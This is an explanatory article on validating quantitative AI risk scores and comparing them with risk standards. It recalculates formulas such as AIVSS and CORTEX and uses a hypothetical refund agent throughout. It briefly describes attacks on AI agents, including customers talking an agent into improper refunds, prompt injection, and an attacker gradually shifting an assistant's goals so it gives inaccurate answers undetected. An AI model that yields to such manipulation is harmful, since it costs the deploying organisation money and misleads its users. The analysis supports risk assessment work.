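# Validating quantitative risk scores for AI systems, and comparing them with risk management standards

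## What an AI risk score is, and what validating one means

An AI risk score is a number or tier that summarises how much harm an AI system, or a weakness in one, might cause. Someone rates the system on a few qualities, usually the likelihood of a failure and its impact (some sources write "severity"), and a formula called an aggregation rule combines the ratings into one composite risk score. Organisations use these scores to decide which systems to review first and which systems' actions need a person's approval. Validating a score means gathering evidence that it is good enough for the decision it is used to make.

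In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model with access to order and payment systems that can issue refunds without staff approval. A reviewer assesses the risk that the agent will pay refunds the retailer's policy does not allow, because it misreads orders or because customers talk it into paying. The reviewer rates this event 3 of 5 for likelihood and 4 of 5 for impact, multiplies the two, and reports a score of 12 out of a possible 25. A manager then has to decide whether to rely on this score.

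The reviewer's 12 can't be right or wrong until somebody defines what the 3 and the 4 mean. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is for public-sector teams that buy or build AI, has users score each risk in the same way and defines the levels with quantities. A likelihood of 3 means a probability of 20% to 50%, and an impact of 4 means, among other things, a financial loss of £200,000 to £1 million. Under these definitions, the 12 becomes a claim that could turn out to be false, namely that there is a 20% to 50% chance of improper refunds and that they would cost the retailer between £200,000 and £1 million. The expected loss (probability times cost) is then between £40,000 and £500,000.

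That statement is still incomplete, because the toolkit's likelihood scale doesn't specify a time period. Suppose the chance of the event is 30% in any one month and the months are independent. The chance of at least one event in a year is then 1 − 0.7¹², or about 98.6%. That is a 5 on the same scale, so the score rises from 12 to 20 even though the agent hasn't changed. The manager also needs to know whether the reviewer scored the agent with or without its safeguards, such as a cap on each refund. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and a residual score of 12 is more concerning than a 12 for an agent that has no safeguards yet.

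### Risk and the scales that express it

Combining likelihood with impact follows from a common definition of risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risk, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act has nearly the same definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more broadly. Its general guideline, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry reproduces this definition with a note that people usually express risk through events, their consequences and their likelihood.

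None of these definitions requires multiplication. "Composite" and "combination" could describe a lookup table as well as a product. Multiplying a real probability by a real amount of money gives the average loss over many repetitions. The reviewer's 3 and 4 are not a real probability and a real amount of money, so their product doesn't have that clear meaning.

How much less depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out four types, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reprints a later table with examples of each:

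- On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like the numbers on players' shirts.
- On an ordinal scale they give an order with no known distances, as with the hardness of minerals.
- On an interval scale the distances are equal but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius.
- On a ratio scale there is a true zero as well, as with length, so that "twice as much" makes sense.

The reviewer's ratings are ordinal, whereas pounds lost to improper refunds form a ratio scale. A product of ordinal ratings can mislead because the distance between a 3 and a 4 is undefined. Statisticians have long disputed how strictly Stevens's types should govern data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who use the terms have neither answered the early criticisms nor kept up with later developments in data analysis.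 They object to treating the types as rules for choosing statistics, but their objection does not give the manager a defined distance between a 3 and a 4.

### What a score describes and what people use it for

Scores that look alike can describe different things. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10, describes a vulnerability. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The US National Vulnerability Database publishes only the part of the score that reflects a flaw's innate characteristics, and leaves out the part that adjusts for a particular organisation. A flaw in a software library would therefore have the same published score, say 9.1, in the refund agent and in a hobbyist's project that can't access anyone's money.

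The reviewer's score of 12, by contrast, applies to a system in a particular setting. If the same language model only drafted replies for staff to approve, the ratings would have to change even though the model had not. *CORTEX* (2025), a composite score for AI, has features of both approaches because it grades groups of vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), for a stated kind of deployment.

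*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline, explains how to record the risks of individual systems in registers and combine them into one profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), describes expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with risks unrelated to technology. A board can compare a 12 for the refund agent with a 12 for a warehouse fire only if both scores are based on the same bands of probability and loss.

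Validation depends as much on the score's purpose as on the object being scored. If the manager only wants to know whether to review the refund agent before the retailer's product-search tool, the score just needs to rank the two correctly. Evidence for this use would be that systems with higher scores turn out to be riskier.

Sorting systems into tiers takes more evidence than ranking them. Suppose the retailer requires human approval of refunds for any agent that scores 10 or above. Even if the scores rank systems perfectly, that threshold could be in the wrong place, so the retailer needs evidence that the extra cost of approval is justified for systems at or just above 10 but not for those just below. Small disagreements about ratings also matter more near the threshold. If the reviewer had chosen 2 for likelihood, the score would have been 8, and the agent would have kept paying refunds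 without approval.

To set aside money for losses or buy insurance, the retailer needs to estimate how large the losses will be, which a correct ranking or a well-placed threshold does not provide. It needs probabilities over a stated period and losses in pounds, with evidence that past estimates of both were about right.

A legal tier is also different, because it comes from rules about kinds of application. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists customer-service chatbots among the AI applications that face minimal or no rules under the AI Act. A score of 12 on the retailer's scale is consistent with that classification, because the Act's tiers determine a company's legal duties and don't forecast what one retailer will lose on refunds.

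Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an institution must show validity for the particular claim it makes and the particular use it intends. Their paper is about AI systems used to assess people, such as hiring tools, but the principle also applies to scores used to assess AI systems. The manager can't validate the score of 12 in general, only for a particular use, such as ranking or deciding who approves refunds.

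### Verification, then validation

Verification comes first and is much easier than validation. Verifying a score means checking that the formula does what its developers say it does. Even for a simple score like the refund agent's 3 × 4 = 12, the instructions can allow more than one calculation. When one risk has several outcomes, the UK government's toolkit lets a team either weight the outcomes and combine them or take the highest impact. Suppose improper refunds rate 4 for financial loss and 2 for disruption to staff. Taking the highest gives an impact of 4 and a score of 12. Weighting the two equally gives an impact of 3 and a score of 9. Both scores follow the toolkit, so a checker cannot verify either one without knowing which option the team chose. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) recommends that any summary metric come with an explanation of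 how it was calculated and what each component contributed.

Validation has to follow verification because a formula can pass verification and still measure nothing of interest. The vocabulary of validation comes mostly from psychology, education and political science. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied that vocabulary to computer systems that score people. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and must be argued for with several sorts of evidence.

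Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the measurement was probably at fault. They concentrate on repetition over time and set aside agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. But agreement between raters matters for a score like the refund agent's, which is calculated from two human judgements. If a second reviewer reads the same documents and gives ratings of 2 and 5, the score is 10 instead of 12, and the similar scores hide a disagreement about both ratings. A reliable score can still change between reviews, and it should if the retailer has raised the agent's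 refund limit from £50 to £500.

High agreement among reviewers does not by itself show that their scores are accurate. Ten reviewers who all copy the vendor's own assurances will agree perfectly, and so will ten who share the same misconception. Mukundan and colleagues make the more general point that indicators may agree because they share an institutional bias.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to find the patients who most need extra care. Many of these models use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

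A reviewer might well make a similar mistake with the refund agent by basing the likelihood rating on customer complaints, which are easy to count. Customers who receive money in error have no reason to complain, so the count would mostly capture refunds wrongly refused, and an agent that approved every refund would appear very safe. CVSS scores have a similar problem. When a vendor discloses a flaw but publishes no details, NIST's database staff assume the worst and score it 10.0, so a 10.0 can reflect either extreme severity or a lack of information.

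Coverage is also part of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how developers evaluate AI agents, defines content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject or only an easily measurable part. If the retailer rates impact only by its own losses, its score of 12 leaves out the customers whom the agent wrongly turns away. Whether to include them is partly a value judgment, so a statistical test can't settle it.

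Piorkowski and colleagues also ask that a metric be sensitive enough to reflect real improvements. If a new cap on refunds cut the worst plausible loss from £900,000 to £250,000, the score would stay at 12, because both amounts are a 4 under the UK government's bands.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score made beforehand forecasts what later happens. A composite score especially needs this evidence, because it can be internally consistent but unrelated to anything outside it. *AgentPulse* (2026), which ranks AI agents using 18 signals, acknowledges that such a ranking might reflect only its own aggregation rule. It therefore tested whether benchmark results and user sentiment alone could predict signals that the ranking does not include. It left out two other components because both contained data from the code-hosting site GitHub, which would have correlated automatically with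 any outcome taken from the same site. The retailer needs the same precaution. If reviewers set the likelihood rating by looking at last year's improper refunds, the score's agreement with those refunds is not evidence that the score can predict them.

A fair test would have the retailer score all its agents in January and count improper refunds until December. It should then divide each agent's count by its exposure, meaning how much the agent was used. (Some scoring schemes use "exposure" to mean openness to attack.) An agent with 30 improper refunds in 100,000 requests has a rate of 3 per 10,000. Another with 10 in 5,000 has a rate of 20 per 10,000, which is worse despite the smaller count. One agent's record cannot validate the 12, whatever happens that year, because an event with a 35% chance often doesn't happen. If a high score leads the manager to add safeguards, they may prevent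 the incidents that would have confirmed the score, so the retailer has to record what it changed and when. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) proposes a rating for software companies and states that the rating has not yet been empirically validated. It calls for independent assessments of the same company and for following companies over time.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It applies only to the likelihood rating, and only if that rating stands for a probability over a set period. Suppose the retailer defines a 3 as a 20% to 50% chance of paying improper refunds within one year. Of 50 agents rated 3, roughly 10 to 25 should then do so within the year. If only two do, the reviewers are overstating the likelihood, though their ranking may still be right if agents rated 4 fail more often than agents rated 3. Ratings can also be calibrated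 without distinguishing between agents. If 30% of the retailer's agents pay improper refunds in a typical year, a reviewer who gives every agent a 30% chance is well calibrated but doesn't help the retailer decide which agents to fix.

### Scores and risk management standards

A risk management standard sets out a process for an organisation: who is responsible, when to assess risks, what to record, how to decide on safeguards and when to review them. A score is one possible output of that process. In 2022, Piorkowski and colleagues found that proposals for managing AI risk were primarily qualitative and that the rules did not yet specify what values any measurement should reach. They contrast this with mature industries, where rules specify measurements as well as processes. American law, for example, limits how many kilowatt-hours a year a refrigerator of a given capacity may use, and an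 inspector can check compliance with a meter.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, takes what ISO describes as a process-oriented approach. The full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It requires an organisation to design its risk assessments so that repeating them can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", but it prescribes no scale or formula. A retailer could follow the standard and report its refund risk as a 12, as an estimate in pounds a year or as the word "high". An auditor who confirms that the retailer carried out its process has not confirmed that the 12 is right. NIST's framework is voluntary and now under revision. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor called the SI Risk Management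 Framework, in which SI stands for "super intelligence".

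## How current scores are calculated, and one recalculated by hand

Because the main standards don't specify a method of assessment, companies, academics and volunteer groups have written their own formulas. Most of these formulas rate how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how freely the system can act, but they combine the ratings in very different ways. Anyone who has the formula and the inputs can recalculate a score. This is the simplest form of verification, and it can reveal consequences that the developers don't mention.

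### AIVSS: a vulnerability score with an addition for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, runs the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026. AIVSS is based on the premise that the same software flaw can do more damage in an agent than in an ordinary program. One example in the guide is a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. This flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

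A reviewer first scores the flaw from 0 to 10 with CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems connected to it. This distinction matters for agents because a compromised agent can often reach many other systems.

The reviewer then rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
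- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity (how hard it is to trace why the agent acted)
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's capabilities fill:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

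AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.50 if neither is known. The default is 0.97, because an attack on an agent is often a piece of text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant over many conversations, so that it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any alarms. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is small. The assistant gets 1 for six factors, including memory and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding the CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds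 to 7.1 and falls in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

Recalculating all ten examples gives the published scores, so the arithmetic is correct. The ratings are harder to reproduce. The assistant gets a 1 for self-modification because the attack changes its goals, but under the rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow or run code they have written. An agent that can change only its own instructions or settings gets 0.5. If the assistant's self-modification rating were 0.5, its score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

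Rearranging the formula shows how much the CVSS score affects the result. If *a* is the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is 10*a* + (1 − *a*) × CVSS. For the online assistant, *a* is about 0.63, so its scores start at 6.3 and each CVSS point adds only 0.37. An agent with a 1 on every factor starts at 9.7, so even its most trivial flaw is Critical (9.0 and above).

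The ten examples show the resulting range compression, in which risks that differ greatly get similar scores. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equal, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for highest priority. The guide also warns that the uplift can significantly change the order of findings, though in these examples it reverses only one pair, both of them Critical.

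For a flaw with strong safeguards, the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score by 0.67. The flaw therefore can't score above 6.7 or be rated worse than Medium, however severe it would otherwise be. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and intend to adjust when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

A safeguard can also be counted in two places in the formula. Suppose the retailer's refund agent has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3, no safeguards, and factor ratings totaling 4.5, including a 1 for autonomy because it pays refunds without approval. Its AIVSS score is 7.4. The retailer then has staff approve every refund. A reviewer who lowers the autonomy rating to 0 gets 6.9. A reviewer who keeps the autonomy rating at 1 and counts the approval step as a strong mitigation gets 4.9, and one who does both gets 4.6. Neither rubric rules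 out any of these methods, so the retailer would have to write down which one it uses before comparing two agents.

The guide tells users not to average AIVSS scores or read anything into the decimals, because the scores don't form an interval scale. The project is also drafting a decision-tree method, in which a team would answer questions to decide what to fix first.

### Multipliers, maximums and averages

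Other schemes combine their ratings differently. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a base rating by three factors. The score is meant to help drug companies decide how much evidence to gather before they rely on an AI agent. The base rating runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The three factors reflect how hard the agent's actions are to reverse (1 to 1.5), how hard its reasoning is to inspect (1 to 1.5), and how much it could affect patients (up to 3).

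An agent that plans and runs analyses of disease and treatment data scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, the lowest score in the High tier. If the company had judged that the agent had no plausible effect on patients, the last multiplier would be 1 and the score would be 8, which is Moderate. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and say they chose values that would spread cases across the tiers.

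A separate rule also overrides the product in the most serious cases, putting every agent with a patient multiplier of 3 in the Very High tier or above. Without this rule, a transparent agent that only looks up information, but does so in direct patient care, would be rated Low, with a score of 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. The rule prevents this obvious error, but it also means that the formula has little effect on the tier where patients have most at stake.

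A chain can also consist entirely of ratings. If a developer rated likelihood, severity and observability (here, how hard a failure is to notice) from 1 to 4 and multiplied them, the score would run from 1 to 64. Only 16 of the 64 numbers could occur, so the scale would look much finer than it is.

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as data sensitivity and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the High tier. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is in the High tier because it handles regulated data.

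Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the highest of the twelve ratings always determines the risk level. They also calculate the average and say that it helps to separate Low from Medium, but it can't, because an agent is Low only if all twelve ratings are 1, and a single 2 is enough to make it Medium. Of their seven example profiles, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low, even though one is a simple assistant that answers questions from documents.

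One of those profiles also contradicts the rubric. It describes agents that make purchases and payments but rates their action authority as 1, the rating for agents that can only read or advise. The rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which would make the profile High, but the published table lists it as Medium. The retailer's refund agent would get a different tier depending on whether a reviewer followed the rubric or copied the example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the ratings differently.

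An average can hide one severe rating, a weakness that ARC tries to avoid. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an agent takes as a weighted average from 0 to 100. With its sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically and an action above 60 goes to a person. Suppose an action gets the worst possible rating on one of four equally weighted dimensions and 0 on the others. Its average is 25, so it goes ahead. *AURA* also measures how unevenly the risk is spread and recommends a review when one or two ratings dominate a low average, but its sample thresholds use only the average.

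Some developers also grade their own models. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* assigns each model a risk score that accounts for its capabilities and autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from models that only answer requests to agents that act without user approval. A model rated MR5 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. The rating determines which procedures apply, but the company still has to decide how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and scored each below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate.

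### CORTEX's formula, step by step

*CORTEX*, from August 2025, combines its ratings in a weighted sum. It suits a full recalculation because its developers published the inputs for all 29 of their vulnerability groups. They built it because, in their view, the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for organisations to manage AI risk but include no way to score and rank particular weaknesses. They intend the scores for risk registers, audits and regulatory checks.

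The likelihood rating runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how many incidents of each kind appear in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The impact rating runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the type of harm. Leaks of personal data and threats to physical safety get a 5, for instance, while false outputs get a 3. Multiplying the two ratings and dividing by 25 gives a number between 0 and 1, here called *x*. A curve then converts *x* into what the developers call a utility score:

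U = 1 − e^(−3x)

The 3 is an adjustable constant, *k*, that sets how sharply the curve bends. U enters the final sum with a weight of 0.35. The other 0.65 of the weight belongs to five modifiers, which describe the system and its setting. For a general-purpose chatbot open to the public, the developers use these values:

| Modifier | What it describes | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
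| Context (C) | Social sensitivity of the setting | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.1050 |
| Governance (G) | Regulation and oversight | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Technical surface (T) | Technical weaknesses and openness to attack | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0600 |
| Environmental exposure (E) | Public access and reach, not amount of use | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0700 |
| Residual risk (R) | Risk that remains after safeguards | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0900 |
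| Total | | | 0.65 | 0.4375 |

Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so *x* is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, and U is 0.909. Its contribution is 0.35 × 0.909, or 0.318. Adding the modifiers' 0.4375 gives 0.756, which is in the High tier (0.70 to 0.84).

The same steps give the published composite score for all 29 groups to three decimal places, so CORTEX, like AIVSS, passes this part of verification. Except for the developers' published scores and inputs, the figures below are new calculations from their formula.

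### Tiers that no chatbot can reach

The chatbot's modifiers contribute 0.4375 to every vulnerability's score. A vulnerability with a likelihood of 0 therefore still scores 0.438, and one with the maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.770, so all possible scores fall within a third of the scale. The Critical tier starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability in this chatbot can be rated Critical.

The Minimal tier, at the other end of the scale, has a similar problem. It covers scores under 0.30, but the modifiers alone contribute 0.35 even when each takes the lowest value in its default range for general-purpose AI, so no score can fall in this tier with these weights and ranges.

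The developers also recommend modifier values for five other types of system. The table shows the lowest and highest scores that each type can get with the default weights and *k* = 3:

| System | Score at zero likelihood | Highest possible score | Tiers within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.358 | 0.690 | Low, Moderate |
| General-purpose chatbot | 0.438 | 0.770 | Low, Moderate, High |
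| Essay grading | 0.503 | 0.835 | Moderate, High |
| Recruitment | 0.530 | 0.863 | Moderate, High, Critical |
| Healthcare diagnosis | 0.563 | 0.895 | Moderate, High, Critical |
| Facial recognition in public | 0.595 | 0.928 | Moderate, High, Critical |

The type of system determines much of the score before anyone considers the weakness itself, although it is reasonable for the same weakness to score higher in a hospital than in a chatbot. A vulnerability in public facial recognition scores 0.595 even when its likelihood is zero, while a chatbot vulnerability needs a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 to reach the same score.

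Within a single system, most of the formula has no effect on the ranking. All 29 chatbot groups share the same five modifiers, and the curve always rises as *x* rises, so the groups rank in the same order as their likelihood multiplied by their impact. Their tiers also depend only on this product. A product of 0 or 1 is Low, 2 to 10 is Moderate, and 12 or more is High. (No two whole-number ratings up to 5 multiply to 11.) A manager who only wants to know which of the chatbot's weaknesses to fix first could use the product alone.

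These results depend on the default weights. The developers let organisations set their own and plan to publish alternatives for healthcare and other fields. A larger weight on U would widen the range of possible scores, and an organisation could move the tier boundaries. But every score the developers published uses the default weights, which they describe as suitable for general-purpose systems open to the public.

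### A curve that flattens where risks are highest

The curve in the published formula is steep at the bottom and nearly flat at the top, which is the opposite of what the developers describe. They write that the curve makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact "escalate disproportionately" in the score.

When impact is 5, raising the likelihood from 0 to 1 increases U from 0 to 0.451. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases U from 0.909 to 0.950, an eleventh as much. The first step adds 0.158 to the final score and the second adds only 0.014. An organisation that followed the scores would therefore see much less benefit in lowering the likelihood of its worst risk by one level than in eliminating a rare one.

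Changing the constant *k* doesn't solve this. The developers recommend values of 4 or 5 to amplify high risks more strongly, but a larger *k* makes the curve level off sooner. With *k* = 5, the step from 4 to 5 raises U by only 0.012.

A curve that bends the other way, such as (e^(3x) − 1) ÷ (e³ − 1), would match their description. This curve also runs from 0 to 1, and it rises by 0.043 over the lowest fifth of the range and by 0.475 over the highest fifth. Using it would keep the chatbot's weaknesses in the same order, since both curves always rise, but would change the gaps between their scores and move some of them to different tiers.

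### Two modifiers with conflicting meanings

A system without logs or human oversight should have a high residual risk, R. The formula adds 0.15 × R to the score, so lowering R lowers the score.

When discussing their results, however, the developers treat a low R as a sign of weak safeguards. They write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs of their simulation. Under the formula, the same reduction in R lowers the score by 0.0075, so the reported change has the wrong sign and is roughly three times too large.

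The confusion would affect anyone who used the discussion to rate R. The default range for R is 0.4 to 0.7. A reviewer who gave a system with no safeguards 0.4 instead of 0.7 would lower its score by 0.045, making the system look safer than it should. That difference is enough to move a weakness near a boundary into a lower tier.

The governance modifier, G, mixes two quantities that can move in opposite directions. For the EU AI Act, a high G means that the law treats one of the system's uses as high-risk, which is a plausible sign that more is at stake. For ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, a high G means that the organisation is well run. *CORTEX* assigns 0.85 to 1.00 to companies with externally validated policies and audits. Since G adds to the risk score, a company that improves its governance gets a higher score.

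If the company behind the chatbot set up an audited management system and its G rose from 0.75 to 0.95, each of the chatbot's scores would rise by 0.03. The score for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a component the company gets from someone else, would rise from 0.682 to 0.712 and move from Moderate to High, even though nothing about the chatbot had become more dangerous. Better governance might also lower R and partly offset the increase, but R would have to fall by 0.20 to cancel it completely.

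A formula could avoid this by rating the stakes and the quality of governance separately, then adding the first and subtracting the second. The developers list a related limitation, that a single number, R, represents all safeguards, and suggest replacing it with ratings for particular controls.

### Incident counts that don't add up

The likelihood ratings are the part of CORTEX most directly linked to recorded events. The developers write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups by hand. The incident counts in their table add up to 624, so about half are missing. If the missing incidents are concentrated in a few groups, including them could change the ranking by frequency and therefore the likelihood ratings.

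The likelihood ratings also don't follow consistently from the incident counts that are given. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and a lack of monitoring each have 12 incidents and an impact of 3, but model extraction has a likelihood of 2 and a lack of monitoring has a 1, so their scores are 0.617 and 0.543. Under the written rule, the top quarter of groups by frequency get a likelihood of 5. That would be about seven of the 29 groups, but only three have a 5. Leaks of personal data rank fourth, with 35 incidents, but have a 4. A 5 would raise their score from 0.756 to 0.770, level with the highest in the table.

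The two groups with a likelihood of 0 have two and three recorded incidents, so a 0 doesn't mean that an event never happens. Because the formula multiplies likelihood by impact, a 0 also keeps differences in impact from affecting the score. Abuse of feedback loops has an impact of 4, and overtrust caused by a misleading interface has an impact of 2, but both score 0.438.

The developers acknowledge that incident databases miss many events and cover some regions and industries better than others. They also didn't divide the counts by how much people used each kind of system, so a type of failure may rank high only because many people use the systems that have it.

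### What the simulated spread measures

The last step in *CORTEX* is a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score many times using randomly drawn inputs. The developers ran 1,000 draws for each of ten of the vulnerability groups. They varied likelihood and impact by up to 10% in either direction and drew each modifier from a bell curve around its usual value. For prompt injection, the median score was 0.755, 90% of draws scored 0.771 or lower, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, was 0.012.

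Most of the standard deviations are close to 0.011. A reader could take this to mean that the scores are accurate to about one hundredth, but the figure follows almost entirely from the amount of randomness that the developers chose to put in. They gave the modifiers these standard deviations:

- context, 0.03
- governance, 0.02
- technical surface, 0.05
- environmental exposure, 0.03
- residual risk, 0.04

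Multiplying the assumed variation in each modifier by the modifier's weight gives its contribution to the spread of the final score: 0.0045, 0.003, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.006. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.010 here. Variation in likelihood and impact adds a little more to the spread. If the developers had assumed twice as much variation in every modifier, the modifiers' part of the spread would have doubled to 0.020 without any new evidence about AI systems.

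The choice of 0.03 or 0.05 would be informative if it were based on data, such as how much independent reviewers disagree when they rate the same chatbot. The developers present no such comparison and describe their input ranges as expert-defined or dependent on context. They call this stage "Bayesian risk aggregation", which suggests updating an estimate with observed data, but the demonstration only samples from the assumed distributions. It also does not compare any score with what later happened to a system.

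Some of the published standard deviations don't follow from the stated inputs either. Two risks, a lack of monitoring and failures to hand a decision over to a person, have the same likelihood, impact and modifiers, so both standard deviations should be about 0.012. With 1,000 draws, chance would usually change that by only about 2%, but the published values are 0.0113 and 0.0150.

The developers also report that different vulnerabilities are sensitive to different modifiers. For instance, they find that prompt injection responds most to technical surface and context, while leaks of personal data respond most to environmental exposure and residual risk. The formula cannot produce such differences. T has the same weight for every vulnerability, so raising it by 0.10 adds 0.010 to every score. The developers also write that increases in environmental exposure raised the score for feedback-loop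 abuse by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs. E would have to rise by 0.20 to 0.30 to do that, which is seven to ten times its assumed standard deviation and should practically never happen in 1,000 draws.

The simulation also keeps the weights and the shape of the curve fixed in every run, although the developers let users change both, and these choices could matter most. Changing *k* from 3 to 4 raises the score for a lack of monitoring from 0.543 to 0.571. This increase of 0.028 is more than twice the published spread, and the incident data have no bearing on the choice of *k*.

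## Checking the scales: what arithmetic ordinal ratings allow

Most of these scores multiply or add ordinal ratings. In measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent things, a conclusion drawn from such ratings is meaningful only if it holds under every relabelling that the scale permits.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces the rule to Stevens, who argued that because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to represent length, a conclusion about length shouldn't depend on which unit someone uses. Adams, Fagot and Robinson turned this into a formal test in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, where a statistic is appropriate for a statement if no permissible change of scale alters whether the statement is true.

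A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, who says that "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo" is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. The claim that a room is twice as warm as the air outside is not meaningful in this sense, because its truth depends on the temperature scale. It is true for 20°C and 10°C, but false for the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, which are 68 and 50.

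The levels of an ordinal scale can be relabelled with any numbers that keep them in order. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and both sets would represent the ratings equally well.

### Rankings that depend on the labels

Suppose risk A has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, and risk B has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. The usual labels put B first, and the doubling labels put A first:

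| Risk | Labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A (lowest likelihood, highest impact) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| B (second likelihood level, third impact level) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Adding the ratings has the same weakness. A totals 6 and a risk rated 3 and 4 totals 7, but with the doubling labels A totals 17 and the other risk totals 12.

If one risk rates at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on at least one, it will rank first under any positive labels that preserve the order of the ratings. When one risk is more likely and the other is worse, either can rank first, depending on the labels chosen for the two scales. This is true of 100 of the 300 pairs of different cells in a five-by-five grid.

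*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army scheme in which changing one label can reverse the ranking of two risks. The scheme labels likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, and its printed scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood label plus 0.6 times the consequence label. Wall notes that nobody explains the labels or the weights. An almost certain event with serious consequences scores 3.8, and a likely event with catastrophic consequences scores 3.6. If the Army had labelled "catastrophic" 5 instead of 4, the likely catastrophe would score 4.2 and rank higher.

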